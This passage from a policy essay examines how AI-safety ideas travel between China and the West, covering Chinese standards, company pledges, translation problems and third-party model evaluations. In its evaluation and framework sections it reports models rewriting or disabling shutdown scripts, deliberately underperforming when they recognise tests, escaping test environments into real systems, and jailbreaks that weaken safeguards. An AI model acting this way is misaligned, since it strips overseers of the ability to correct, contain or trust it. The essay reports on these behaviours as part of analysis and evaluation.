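In a second, less certain case, officials preparing the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms heard from an expert about New York City's public directory of algorithms used by city agencies. The rules created a similar registry for companies. But a Chinese legal scholar had proposed one in 2016, and China already had registries for things as varied as books and the colour of cars, so Sheehan says only that New York may have influenced the rules.

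In both cases the party already wanted to control what people saw online, so foreign work didn't supply the motive, though it helped describe the problem and may have suggested tools. Western essays on superintelligence would have to supply the motive too if officials did not already regard loss of control as a serious problem.

### Whether the coverage influences developers or officials

Duff argues that the essays could follow the same path, and that contributors to outlets such as AI Era and Synced may significantly influence policymakers and key employees of Chinese AI companies. This is plausible, but his study counts articles and views without identifying who read them. His results also suggest that a large audience does not reliably indicate official interest. "Superintelligence Strategy" had the least coverage of the four, yet it was the one that a state-backed think tank discussed.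 Apart from that discussion, The Paper was the only state-affiliated outlet to pick up any of the essays.

The two most widely read essays came out in April 2025 and January 2026, too late to have introduced Chinese officials to the risk of loss of control. TC260, the standards committee, had included that risk in a framework by 2024, and CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, began work in February 2025. The essays may still have made the risk seem more urgent.

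Officials may well have learned of it from scientists instead. Fu Ying, in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, writes that leading Chinese scientists stay in close contact with foreign colleagues and broadly agree with them on AI safety. They also discuss AI safety at home. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* collects statements made mostly in Chinese, many at events with only Chinese audiences, so the speakers were probably not just trying to impress foreigners.

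Chinese policy also changes for domestic reasons. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that the balance between control and growth shifts with China's view of its own technological and economic position. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* reports that party leaders increasingly take account of Chinese academics and commentators who fear that relying too heavily on AI could worsen the country's structural problems. Either a change in how China views its position or this domestic skepticism could lead to stricter rules, even if Western essays had no influence.

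The best evidence of influence would be testimony from decision-makers. Advisers who helped draft a rule protecting delivery workers from scheduling algorithms, for example, told Sheehan that a Chinese magazine exposé had prompted it. Researchers could ask the people who drafted TC260's framework where they found the idea of loss of control. They could also ask engineers at DeepSeek or Moonshot whether they had read the essays and whether they had changed any tests as a result.

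A Chinese standard or company policy could also be evidence of the essays' influence if it adopted a distinctive proposal soon after Chinese media had covered it. Tencent's system card for Hy4 is weaker evidence, because the company could have copied the format from American competitors without reading the essays. Research spending would be another sign. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on a speech by Xi at the World AI Conference suggests watching whether signals like the speech lead to more technical safety research or just to tighter regulation. More research on keeping advanced systems under control would fit the essays' concerns much better than more content rules would, although Chinese scientists could have persuaded the government to fund it without any influence from the essays.

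## Why Chinese safety work seldom reaches Western readers

English readers have no equivalent of AI Era, which summarised "AI 2027" for Chinese readers in less than a day. A few newsletters translate Chinese texts, but they cover only a small part of what is published. When Western specialists know of no Chinese work on a safety problem, they may not have read it, the researchers may not have published it, or nobody may have done it. More translation would help only in the first case.

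These causes need different remedies. If a standard goes unread because it is in Chinese, a translator can help. If test results are unpublished, the company has to release them, a regulator has to force it to, or an outsider has to repeat the tests. If nobody ran the tests, someone has to persuade or pay a laboratory to run them. But a Western reader who searches in English and finds nothing usually can't tell which cause applies, and may assume that no work exists.

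### Work published only in Chinese

Standards are the clearest example of work that Westerners could read but mostly don't. *China x AI Reference list* (Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), a guide to sources for English readers, describes the May 2025 security requirements for generative AI as China's most comprehensive standard on AI safety, but lists the final text only in Chinese. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, had translated an early draft, but the final standard differs from it, so a Western engineer who relied on the translation could get China's rules wrong. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, by contrast, is available in Chinese and English, perhaps because the committee wanted foreigners to read it.

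Chinese institutions' English-language publications are not a representative sample of their work. Shanghai AI Laboratory once published an English-language paper that tested Chinese and Western models for similar hazards but left out politically sensitive content. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took the paper as a sign that "China cares about the same AI safety risks as us." Lingua Sinica's *china chatbot 26* points out that party definitions of safety make up a substantial part of the tests that the Cyberspace Administration sets for Chinese models. Clark may have been right about the laboratory, but someone who had read the Chinese rules would have been more hesitant to generalise from it to the country.

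Chinese experts often publish their opinions on WeChat, where people find articles mostly through subscriptions and friends. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, published a post there about living with AI more capable than people. He expected AI to match his specialist programming within a year but kept working because other companies would build such systems even if he slowed down. He also broke off a comparison between communism and a future ruled by technology companies, saying he was worried about the censors.

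A few weeks after Liu's post, American researchers asked Concordia AI's delegation how seriously Chinese researchers take the risks of AI. In the post, which bears on that question, Liu worried more about jobs and concentrated power than about loss of control. English readers could learn of it because Zhang (2026) translated parts of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* five days after it appeared, when it had already gone viral in China. A more technical post with a few hundred readers would probably have stayed in Chinese. Zhang linked to an archived copy as well as the original because such pages can disappear. Wagner and colleagues did the same for several Chinese pages, but they failed to archive an article about how CAICT tests models.

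Language is not the only obstacle, since American chemists overlooked even Chinese papers written in English. They did so less when someone on either side had a personal link to the other country. AI laboratories in the United States should have many such links. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) covers a sample of 675 authors from the 2019 NeurIPS conference. Of those working at American institutions, 27% had earned their first degree in China and 31% in the United States.

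Many American research groups have a member who could read a Chinese standard in an afternoon. Most of these researchers have no reason to, since they work on algorithms and nobody has asked them about Chinese policy. Some may also prefer not to be seen circulating Chinese government documents. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the American government. A safety team that wanted to follow Chinese work might get further by making this part of someone's job than by hiring another translator.

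### What machine translation leaves out

Software can now translate a Chinese standard in seconds, so the language barrier is much lower than when Ding described it in 2019. The software used to make mistakes that a reader could not detect. ChinAI's *Is translation already dead in the AI era?* reproduces a professional translator's essay about an English abstract, which reported "limited evidence" that bilingual children are slower to learn to speak. In academic English, this means the evidence is too weak to support the conclusion, but Google Translate and ChatGPT both translated it into Chinese as saying there was some evidence.

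That example went from English into Chinese and used tools from about 2024, and current models would probably translate it correctly. The software translated each word acceptably but lost a convention that academics know, and this kind of mistake still matters because official Chinese has many such conventions. Wagner and colleagues warn that machine translation cannot show why a party document uses one term instead of another. A current AI model may be able to explain the choice, but only if the reader suspects that it matters and asks.

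Western readers can easily misjudge a Chinese document's legal status. Two groups of Chinese scholars have drafted texts called "Artificial Intelligence Law", and one group's third version is available in English. Neither text is a government bill, and the legislature's plan for 2025 did not include drafting such a law. The Chinese titles carry the labels "expert suggestion draft" and "scholar suggestion draft". Software can translate these labels, but a newcomer may still not realise how far the texts are from becoming law, or that a technical standard may affect companies much more.

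Official English versions can also mislead, because they sometimes differ from the Chinese. Singer and colleagues reprint both versions of a document that CnAISDA presented at its launch. In the English version, CnAISDA asks scientists and governments to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. In the Chinese version, it asks for early warnings about such systems but does not mention thresholds. The difference is important because a threshold requires the parties to agree in advance on what counts as dangerous. In the association's name, "safety" comes before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues think this may reflect an effort to stress safety to foreigners and development at home.

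In these cases, a Western reader would learn more from a machine translation of the Chinese than from the official English, but would still not know why the order of "development" and "safety" (*anquan*) matters. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) notes that the balance between the two is one of Xi Jinping's central themes. A foreigner might mistake for padding a pairing that a Chinese official would recognise at once.

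### Restricted databases and websites

Western readers sometimes know which document they want but cannot open it. The China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI) is a database that by one estimate holds more than 90% of China's scholarly publications. From 1 April 2023, it cut foreign universities off from part of its collection. Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023) lists theses, conference papers, statistical yearbooks and census data among the blocked material. The Society for Chinese Studies Librarians' *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023) attributes the cut to new oversight requirements that the Cyberspace Administration had imposed the month before.

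The damage was smaller than some headlines suggested. CNKI's database of academic journals, its largest, stayed open, according to Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline*. In The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023), researchers said they had managed to continue their work, although foreigners had also lost access to databases of Chinese company records. CNKI began restoring the missing material in mid-March 2024, according to *Access Restored to CNKI Resources*, CDL's notice to University of California users. The material was available again by April. It included Chinese standards, according to *Chinese regulatory actions impact map* (2023), a notice from East View, CNKI's American distributor.

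An interruption of about a year can't explain why Western safety specialists seldom read Chinese work today. Few of them would have noticed it, because the main foreign users of such databases are China specialists, who have long downloaded anything useful immediately in case it disappears.

Restrictions have hindered attempts to measure Chinese research for longer than they have hindered individual readers. Someone who wants one thesis can log in and read it, but counting articles requires millions of records. ETO counts only articles with an English title or abstract because Chinese policies have made Chinese-language publication data hard to obtain, so it is hard to tell how much safety work appears only in Chinese.

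Many Chinese government websites are also hard to reach from abroad. *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (Brussee, 2026) tested access from 14 countries to 13,508 official Chinese sites and found that foreign users could not reach more than half of them. Only about 10% of the sites explicitly blocked foreigners. Most of the other failures seemed to come from slow or fragmented networks rather than a coordinated policy, so a Western analyst who gets an error message could easily mistake a bad connection for secrecy. The explicit blocking was concentrated among provincial and prefectural governments, so it probably hides local AI plans more often than national rules.

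### Fewer people moving between the two countries

Much of what specialists know never appears in print, such as which laboratory has stopped publishing or whether a company takes a standard seriously. This knowledge reaches foreigners mainly through personal contact, and fewer people now travel between China and the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang reported in December 2025 that daily flights between the countries were still below 30% of their pre-pandemic level. Chinese students have faced visa delays and proposals to ban them outright, and several researchers described American customs officers confiscating and searching electronic devices.

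Researchers already in the United States have mostly stayed. The 2019 conference sample included 100 people who had taken their first degree in China and were working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had moved to Chinese ones. Sheehan and Zhuang consider this good news for the United States, though they see signs that fewer talented graduates are coming from China. In a follow-up study of authors at the 2022 conference, people of Chinese origin made up nearly half of the sample, up from 29%. Between the two conferences, the share of the sample working at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%, while the share at American institutions fell from 59% to 42%.

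Keeping Chinese researchers in the United States helps American research more than it helps close the information gap. Anyone in the group of 87 who left China before 2019 did so before ChatGPT or most of China's frontier-safety institutions existed. Some will have kept up through friends and visits, but they no longer have an insider's knowledge of the field there. New arrivals would bring more recent knowledge, but there may now be fewer of them.

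People who return to China bring knowledge of the West with them. Yang Zhilin studied at Tsinghua, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and went home to found Moonshot. He presumably knows how American researchers think far better than most of them know Moonshot. The sample is small and consists of successful AI researchers rather than safety specialists, but such moves would widen the information gap even if both sides published everything.

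### Safety tests that companies do not publish

Thorbecke's figure that only 3.6% of model releases came with a safety report apparently comes from SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published, model-specific safety results for 31 of them, and only nine had results available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813. The remaining 13 presumably had some disclosure that the firm couldn't match to a particular model.

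The count measures publication, not how many models the companies tested. SemiAnalysis would have recorded a release the same way whether the company tested the model thoroughly and kept the results internal or didn't test it at all. DeepSeek reportedly tests for frontier risks in private. The other companies could be more careful than their publications suggest, or just as careless. To find out, an outsider would need internal records, interviews with staff or any filings the companies have made with regulators.

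The percentage also depends on what counts as a model. The nine companies released about 95 models each, and many were probably small or specialised versions that pose little danger. Counting only each company's most capable model would be more informative about frontier risk. Separate figures for each year would also be more informative, because few developers anywhere published safety tests in 2021.

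SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese companies, so its result does not show that they disclose less than Western ones. OpenAI and Anthropic usually publish a system card with a major model, and they are almost certainly ahead on that narrower measure. But Western companies also release many minor models. A fair comparison would apply the same rule to every release by companies such as Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, and some of them might also have low percentages.

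Outside testers can supply some of the missing information. In November 2026 Concordia AI published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, which DeepSeek had commissioned. Concordia AI's researchers compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with its predecessor, two other Chinese models and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. They tested it with and without guardrails (extra safeguards around a model) and tried to trick it into ignoring its safety training.

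| Area | What Concordia AI found |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The model helps users find and exploit software flaws but cannot complete an attack on a live target by itself |
| Biological risks | It beats human baselines on some tests and may help users with laboratory problems |
| Chemical risks | It knows a lot of chemistry but falls short of the strongest models tested |
| Harmful manipulation | Its manipulation is easier to spot than its predecessor's, but it avoids harmful persuasion less reliably than other models |
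| Loss of control | It has limited ability to copy or improve itself, but it rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them |

The DeepSeek model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best models in all five areas, but its safeguards were fragile. When testers adapted their attacks to get around the safeguards, its safety scores fell roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails restored 18 to 47 points. This matters more for DeepSeek than for a company that keeps its models on its own servers, because anyone can download DeepSeek's model and run it without guardrails.

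DeepSeek paid Concordia AI a fee that was fixed in advance and did not depend on the results. Concordia AI designed, ran and interpreted the tests, and DeepSeek had no right to review, revise or veto the findings. These are good terms, and the unflattering shutdown result suggests they worked. They still leave some incentive to please the developer, since an evaluator may hope for another commission. Concordia AI tested the model only through its public interface, so it could not report what DeepSeek's own staff had tested or what they knew before release. The version number suggests the model dates from August, so the assessment came about three months too late for anyone deciding whether to use the model at launch.

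A month earlier, a Beijing group called Fangcun AI had tested another DeepSeek model without the company's help. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) calls this an unusual public assessment of a Chinese model by a Chinese group. Fangcun found that the model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after being warned that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2% when explicitly told to allow shutdown. Both groups noticed that the models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested, so their behaviour outside tests could be worse.

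Both groups also found that DeepSeek's newer models were safer than earlier ones in several respects. This is indirect evidence that the company does safety work it has not described, though some of the improvement could be a side effect of better training in general. Other Chinese companies have begun to disclose more. The newsletter Inferential Gap (2026) credited Z.AI, formerly called Zhipu, with two of the most significant frontier-safety moves by any Chinese developer, both within little more than a month. Together with Tencent's system card, these cases suggest that the SemiAnalysis percentage, which mostly covers earlier years, understates current practice at the leading companies.

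It is much harder to show that work was never done. Low public spending is one clue. In 2023 China's main funder of basic research invited applications for six projects worth about $70,000 each, and two of the six topics were directly relevant to AI safety. Wagner and colleagues cite these tiny sums, but they know of no systematic analysis of Chinese safety funding and suspect that companies spend more. With budgets unpublished, low public spending is not enough to show that the work is missing.

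### The founding of CnAISDA

CnAISDA was obscure for months, even though it is easier to check whether an institution exists than whether an engineer ran a test. During 2024, several groups in China seemed to be competing to become the country's safety institute, and some websites claimed to represent such an institute. One site named nobody and used the same Chinese name that CnAISDA later adopted, with a different English translation. When the international network of safety institutes first met in San Francisco that November, China was not among its ten members, and foreign observers could only guess why.

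Chinese readers had slightly more information. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership adopted the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The official explanation of the decision mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, while a provincial official writing in the *People's Daily* called for research on "frontier safety technology". These texts were public, but readers could not have learned from them that the government would back a new institute, or which one.

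DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, examined CnAISDA's website on 6 February 2025, five days before the association's launch in Paris. The site was only in English and had many dead links. It listed eight member institutions and ten experts, but not the people in charge. DigiChina found only a few references to the association on Chinese social media, so the Chinese public knew little more about it than the Western public did.

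Western specialists took an early interest in CnAISDA. DigiChina published its analysis before the association had held its first event, and the first thorough study, by Singer and colleagues, came four months later. They conducted dozens of interviews and surveyed hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents, but could not establish which part of the government supported the association. They thought it might be the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, had written in a Hong Kong newspaper that the association had government support, but its website did not mention her.

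Translation could not have helped much here, because the association had published so little in any language. People in Beijing knew what its relationship with the government was but had not published that information. Interviews were the best way to find out more, so the decline in travel makes such questions harder to answer.

CnAISDA probably had no testing programme of its own, rather than a secret one. Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had separate staff, research teams or a budget, whereas the British institute began with £50 million a year and grew to more than 100 full-time staff. Several of CnAISDA's members test models, although outsiders sometimes cannot judge the quality of their tests. A foreign official who wanted to compare results with CnAISDA would have had to approach those members separately or persuade the Chinese government to fund a testing team.

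## What Chinese safety work contains, and how it is misread

Western readers can misunderstand a Chinese document on AI safety even when it is well translated. The word translated as "safety" is usually *anquan*, which Chinese officials apply to harms that English speakers would rarely group together. Some Western readers dismiss Chinese safety work as censorship or imitation. Others see a familiar phrase and assume that both countries are worried about the same thing.

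### What *anquan* covers

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so translators have to choose between them. The cover of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the standards committee's latest guidance on AI risks, uses "safety" in the title but "cybersecurity" in the committee's name. The English translation of a pledge that Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024 uses both "safety" and "security" for *anquan*.

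| Chinese | English | Where the phrase appears |
|---|---|---|
| 人工智能安全 | AI safety | Title of the TC260 framework |
| 人工智能安全 | AI safety and security | Company pledge of December 2024 |
| 网络安全 | Cybersecurity | TC260's own name |
| 国家安全 | National security | The framework's list of interests that AI may endanger |

TC260's list of *anquan* risks includes invented facts, biased decisions, illegal content, leaks of personal data, robots that injure people and automated cyberattacks. Its category of risks inherent in the technology includes both models that deceive their testers, which an American engineer would call a safety problem, and countries' use of export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software, which the engineer would call a trade dispute.

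The word also covers threats to Communist Party rule. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, listed six AI risks, starting with politics. He wrote that AI was "directly threatening our political security, institutional security, and ideological security" (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). The translator Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, explains one of the ministry's fears, that AI can produce persuasive, human-sounding text cheaply enough to weaken the party's hold on power. Western governments also worry about large volumes of AI propaganda, but they don't generally treat criticism of the ruling party as a safety problem.

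English usage isn't precise either. Western specialists disagree about whether "AI safety" includes biased hiring software or chatbots that encourage suicide. Anyone comparing the two countries therefore has to ask which harm a writer means, whether the document is in Chinese or English.

### The company pledge of December 2024

An industry alliance under CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, released the December pledge, and seventeen companies signed it, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. The companies proposed a system for testing models during development, including red-teaming, in which testers ask hostile questions to see whether a model gives harmful answers. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the pledge closely follows the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that developers from several countries made at a summit in Seoul earlier that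 year.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw the pledge as evidence that Chinese and foreign developers agree on safeguards against catastrophic risks, and called this "a surprising consensus". Alex Colville of the China Media Project disagreed in 2025. He thinks the signatories probably understood "AI safety and security" in the Chinese Communist Party's sense, which puts political security first and expects companies to help maintain it.

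Comparing the Chinese and English wording cannot settle the dispute. The English phrase looks like a promise about two subjects, while the Chinese title has only *anquan*, a word that drafters worried about runaway AI and drafters worried about banned political content would both have used. The promise of red-teaming is equally ambiguous in both languages, because its meaning depends on what the testers ask.

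Colville looked for those questions in standards for generative AI that the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, released in 2025. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering every language their service supports, and update it at least once a month. They must guard against 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Ten of the 17 signatories contributed to the standards. A body that helped draft the standards also helped write a set of sample questions that treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

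Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The DeepSeek and Zhipu models replied only that the government was working hard to preserve the traditions of all ethnic groups. Alibaba's model suggested some programmes but steered the user towards official ones.

This is strong evidence that Chinese developers control political content, but weaker evidence about what they meant by the pledge. A company cannot legally launch a public chatbot in China without meeting the regulator's standards, so it has good reason to help write those standards regardless of its views on catastrophic risks. The chatbots would presumably have given the same answers even if their makers had also thoroughly tested whether they would help with biological weapons.

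Singer's evidence has a different weakness, which is that Chinese companies could have adopted the Seoul wording without sharing the concern behind it, and signing required little of them. The resemblance shows most clearly that whoever drafted the pledge knew the Seoul text well, which supports the claim that Chinese specialists follow Western work.

Singer was describing a procedure, and Colville was describing what Chinese law requires that procedure to catch, so both could be right. A company can use the same red team to check for slogans about Taiwan and recipes for nerve gas. An outsider would need the company's test questions and results to find out how much effort goes into each.

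In July 2025 companies renewed the pledge under the name of CnAISDA. The new version put slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek was missing from the second round, but it later paid Concordia AI to assess one of its models for severe risks, so its absence need not mean that it had lost interest in safety.

### Evidence that China takes frontier risk seriously

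TC260 has included loss of control in all three editions of its framework. When the first edition came out, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* noted its attention to frontier risks. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes how the second edition developed the loss-of-control scenario, and TC260 went considerably further in the third.

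| Edition | Date | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2024 | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control |
| 2.0 | September 2025 | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first; preventing loss of control becomes a governing principle |
| 3.0 | September 2026 | AI already shows signs of accelerating its own development; some models have resisted shutdown or deceived testers |

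*What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) highlights the passage on self-acceleration. By then, TC260 no longer treated loss of control only as a future possibility. Its drafters now ask whether AI's speed and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control.

They also give examples from industry reports. Some models disabled shutdown scripts to finish a task, and others deliberately did badly when they recognised a test. Models also broke out of their test environments and into real systems to improve their scores. This last example probably refers to the OpenAI agents that escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026. If so, an American incident took only about two months to reach Chinese guidance.

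In the framework, TC260 acknowledges that users may remove or weaken the safeguards on open-weight models, which anyone can download, and that a developer can't update every copy to fix a fault. This is an awkward admission because Chinese developers have promoted these models, and drafters who only wanted to make Chinese AI look responsible would probably have left it out.

The framework is non-binding guidance, but it comes from people who can influence binding rules. The Cyberspace Administration directed the project, and the Carnegie Endowment expects it to give early signs of technical standards and possibly regulations. In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Under these guidelines, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour by agents, and users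 should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control". In September Concordia AI reported that China's regulator had also warned of loss of control and the use of AI to create biological dangers. Chinese officials had a domestic warning in August, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British AI Security Institute test environment.

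Shanghai AI Laboratory has produced some of the most important technical work. In July 2025 it published, with Concordia AI, a detailed process for monitoring and managing frontier risks, then used that process to evaluate Chinese and foreign models. AI Frontiers calls this a significant step because Chinese evaluators had previously done little on strategic deception or on the spread of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's testing software, which should make its results easier to compare with British ones. This work persuaded Jack Clark of Anthropic that China cares about the same risks.

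The laboratory's researchers later helped build PACEbench, a hacking test with several connected machines and realistic defences. None of the seven models they tested in 2025 could get past real defences such as a web firewall, and they concluded that models at the time posed no significant threat in real attacks. That conclusion is now out of date, because TC260 reported in September 2026 that advanced models had repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks and broken the limits of test environments.

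Some Chinese scholars want the state to be able to stop dangerous AI work. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, led one of the two groups that have drafted unofficial AI laws. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises an essay in which Zhou proposes that China's cabinet should have the power to suspend the development or deployment of AI that threatens human survival. Zhou wants strict conditions on this power to prevent abuse, and admits that Chinese lawyers do not all agree that the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

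Much of this material is written for developers and lawyers inside China, so it is hard to explain as a show for foreigners. The regulator has also moved from describing a distant scenario to telling companies what their agents must not do. The government would have had little reason to do either if it regarded loss of control as a Western fantasy.

### Evidence for doubt

In a report published on 24 November 2025, CAICT, whose industry alliance released the company pledge, ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology involved. It rated loss of control over human-level AI "medium-low priority", below data leaks from chatbots in certain industries. CAICT considered loss of control extremely severe but unlikely in the near term, and recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

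This is a considered position, and some Western researchers would have agreed with it at the time. Its weakness is that a small chance of enormous harm can matter more than frequent small leaks, and developers who wait for the technology to mature may have too little time to prepare. CAICT also published it ten months before TC260 wrote that self-acceleration was already visible. The two bodies answer to different parts of the government, so one may be more worried than the other.

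The ranking does not come from ignorance of foreign work either. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that CAICT's report draws on a German study of ways to trick chatbots, an international list of software vulnerabilities and Stanford's AI Index. Ding learned of several developments from CAICT's report. But some of the report's evidence on advanced AI is poor. It cites a chess game, featured in a YouTube video, in which DeepSeek's chatbot won by persuading ChatGPT that the rules had changed. It also cites AI agents talking in a non-human language as an example of self-awareness, though machines could do this without being aware of anything.

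CAICT devoted far more effort to cyberattacks. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI and rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm unmodified. The models rejected fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced tricks to bypass their safeguards. A Western company would recognise these as frontier-risk results. However, the report did not cover biological, chemical and nuclear dangers, which CAICT's president had previously called important.

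Chinese companies' record of keeping their promises is also a reason for doubt. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. Compliance was patchy in other countries too, and Tencent and Z.AI took notable steps in 2026. But for the first year or so, outsiders could infer very little about what a Chinese company would do from its signature.

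Some Chinese safety testing projects started well and then stalled. In ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, Ding checked on three safety benchmarks, or standard sets of tests, in 2025. SuperCLUE-Safety had apparently not added any models since January 2024, although the same group updated its other benchmarks about weekly. Flames, by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, had not changed since December 2023.

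CAICT published new results every quarter, but its tests became narrower. In April 2024 they covered models' desire for power and hostility to humanity, while the results for early 2025 covered only whether models made up facts. CAICT also did not say which company earned which score, so developers with poor results faced little public pressure to improve.

Ding thought "abandoned" was probably too harsh, because developers can run the tests themselves or use foreign ones. Shanghai AI Laboratory also published its frontier-risk evaluations soon afterwards, so its researchers may have lost interest in an old benchmark but not in safety. The narrowing of CAICT's tests is more worrying because the official programme continued but dropped the questions most relevant to loss of control.

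Most detailed Chinese rules still concern more ordinary problems. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* found that the country's first national standards on AI security focused on current harms rather than frontier risks. *AI Safety in China #23* reports that TC260's 2025 guidelines for responding to AI emergencies don't explicitly address frontier risks either. The committee later published a 90-page report on agents. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* lists the report's main subjects as data leaks, unauthorised use of software tools and failures that spread between systems. But the report also includes ways to limit an agent's independence and intervene when something goes wrong.

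Chinese experts may also have less influence on policy than foreigners expect. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that academic debate in China is intense but seems to have limited effect on policy. Since issuing its rules on generative AI, the Cyberspace Administration has been slow to add binding rules and has relied on TC260's annual updates. If academic influence is this limited, Zhou's proposal for emergency powers is better evidence of what Chinese scholars can discuss than of what the government will do.

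### Regime security and borrowed ideas

Some critics see a deeper problem than weak rules. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) argues that ideological control and regime security are central to what Beijing means by AI safety. The state also decides who may disagree. When Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, warned that a planned national online ID system would extend state control, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. On this view, Chinese experts talk about frontier risk because the state currently allows it, and foreigners cannot tell what they would say if they were free. Colville adds that AI can help authoritarian governments manipulate public opinion, which some Western specialists count among the catastrophic risks. China's version of safety could therefore increase a danger that Western safety work is meant to reduce.

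Wang is right that public agreement among Chinese experts is weak evidence of what they all think. But the government's concern about runaway AI may still be sincere, because a party that wants to control information, companies and the army has its own reasons to fear a system that nobody controls. Wang also thinks that some cooperation with China on catastrophic risks is necessary, even though the two sides define the threat differently.

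Another criticism is that China's safety community is small and repeats Western ideas. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (Lao Mein, 2023), a forum post from inside China, makes this case. Lao Mein found Chinese safety forums full of expatriates translating Western concepts, and knew of only one technical group, funded entirely by its founder. The post argues that a line about AI risk in a Chinese paper proves nothing, because scientists have learned to use the right phrases to get published. It adds that no scientist would want to tell a friend in the Politburo that China should limit AI on the advice of a few Americans while the American government was trying to cripple the Chinese industry.

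The post's argument about incentives is still reasonable, but its description of the field is badly out of date. Even at the time, one commenter objected that the post offered almost no evidence. Since then, China has published three editions of the TC260 framework, a state-backed laboratory has run frontier-risk evaluations, and Chinese researchers have written thousands of academic papers on AI safety in the broad sense.

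Chinese safety work still borrows from abroad, as the Seoul wording in the pledge and the British software in Shanghai show. But testing for deception is real safety work even when the tool is British. AI Frontiers makes a more defensible version of the criticism, that the Chinese field is still much less mature than the American one and that the government gives frontier safety a lower priority than growth.

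### Mistakes in both directions

A Western reader who regards *anquan* as a polite word for censorship will overlook useful work. CAICT's tests of coding models, for example, concern software that people outside China can download, so the results matter directly to an American company defending itself against hackers. A reader who stopped at the "medium-low priority" ranking would also miss these tests, because that ranking applies to loss of control rather than the misuse they examine.

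A reader who heard only that Beijing had issued two warnings about AI in September 2026 might make the opposite mistake and conclude that officials there had come round to the Western view. But Chen's essay, published on 13 September in the Cyberspace Administration's journal, began with threats to the political system and named American models as a danger to Chinese infrastructure. TC260's third framework, prepared under the guidance of the same regulator, came out the next day at the opening of a national cybersecurity week in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The framework, by contrast, described models that escape human control.

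"Loss of control" can mislead in the same way. In the May guidelines, "operational loss of control" appears beside software vulnerabilities and corrupted data, so it seems to mean an agent that misbehaves during ordinary work. CAICT's ranking, however, concerns human-level AI that becomes self-aware, and the first TC260 framework described AI competing with humans for power. A Chinese regulator and an American researcher could agree that preventing loss of control is urgent even if one is thinking of an agent that deletes a customer's files and the other of human extinction.

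Even when both sides fear the same thing, they may want different remedies. TC260 calls for equal weight on development and *anquan* in its third framework, but describes promoting innovation as the first priority. Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that China dismissed American proposals for a slowdown even as it warned that AI threatened the country's stability. Xi's statement that AI must remain under human control does not specify how fast companies may develop it or which humans should be in charge.

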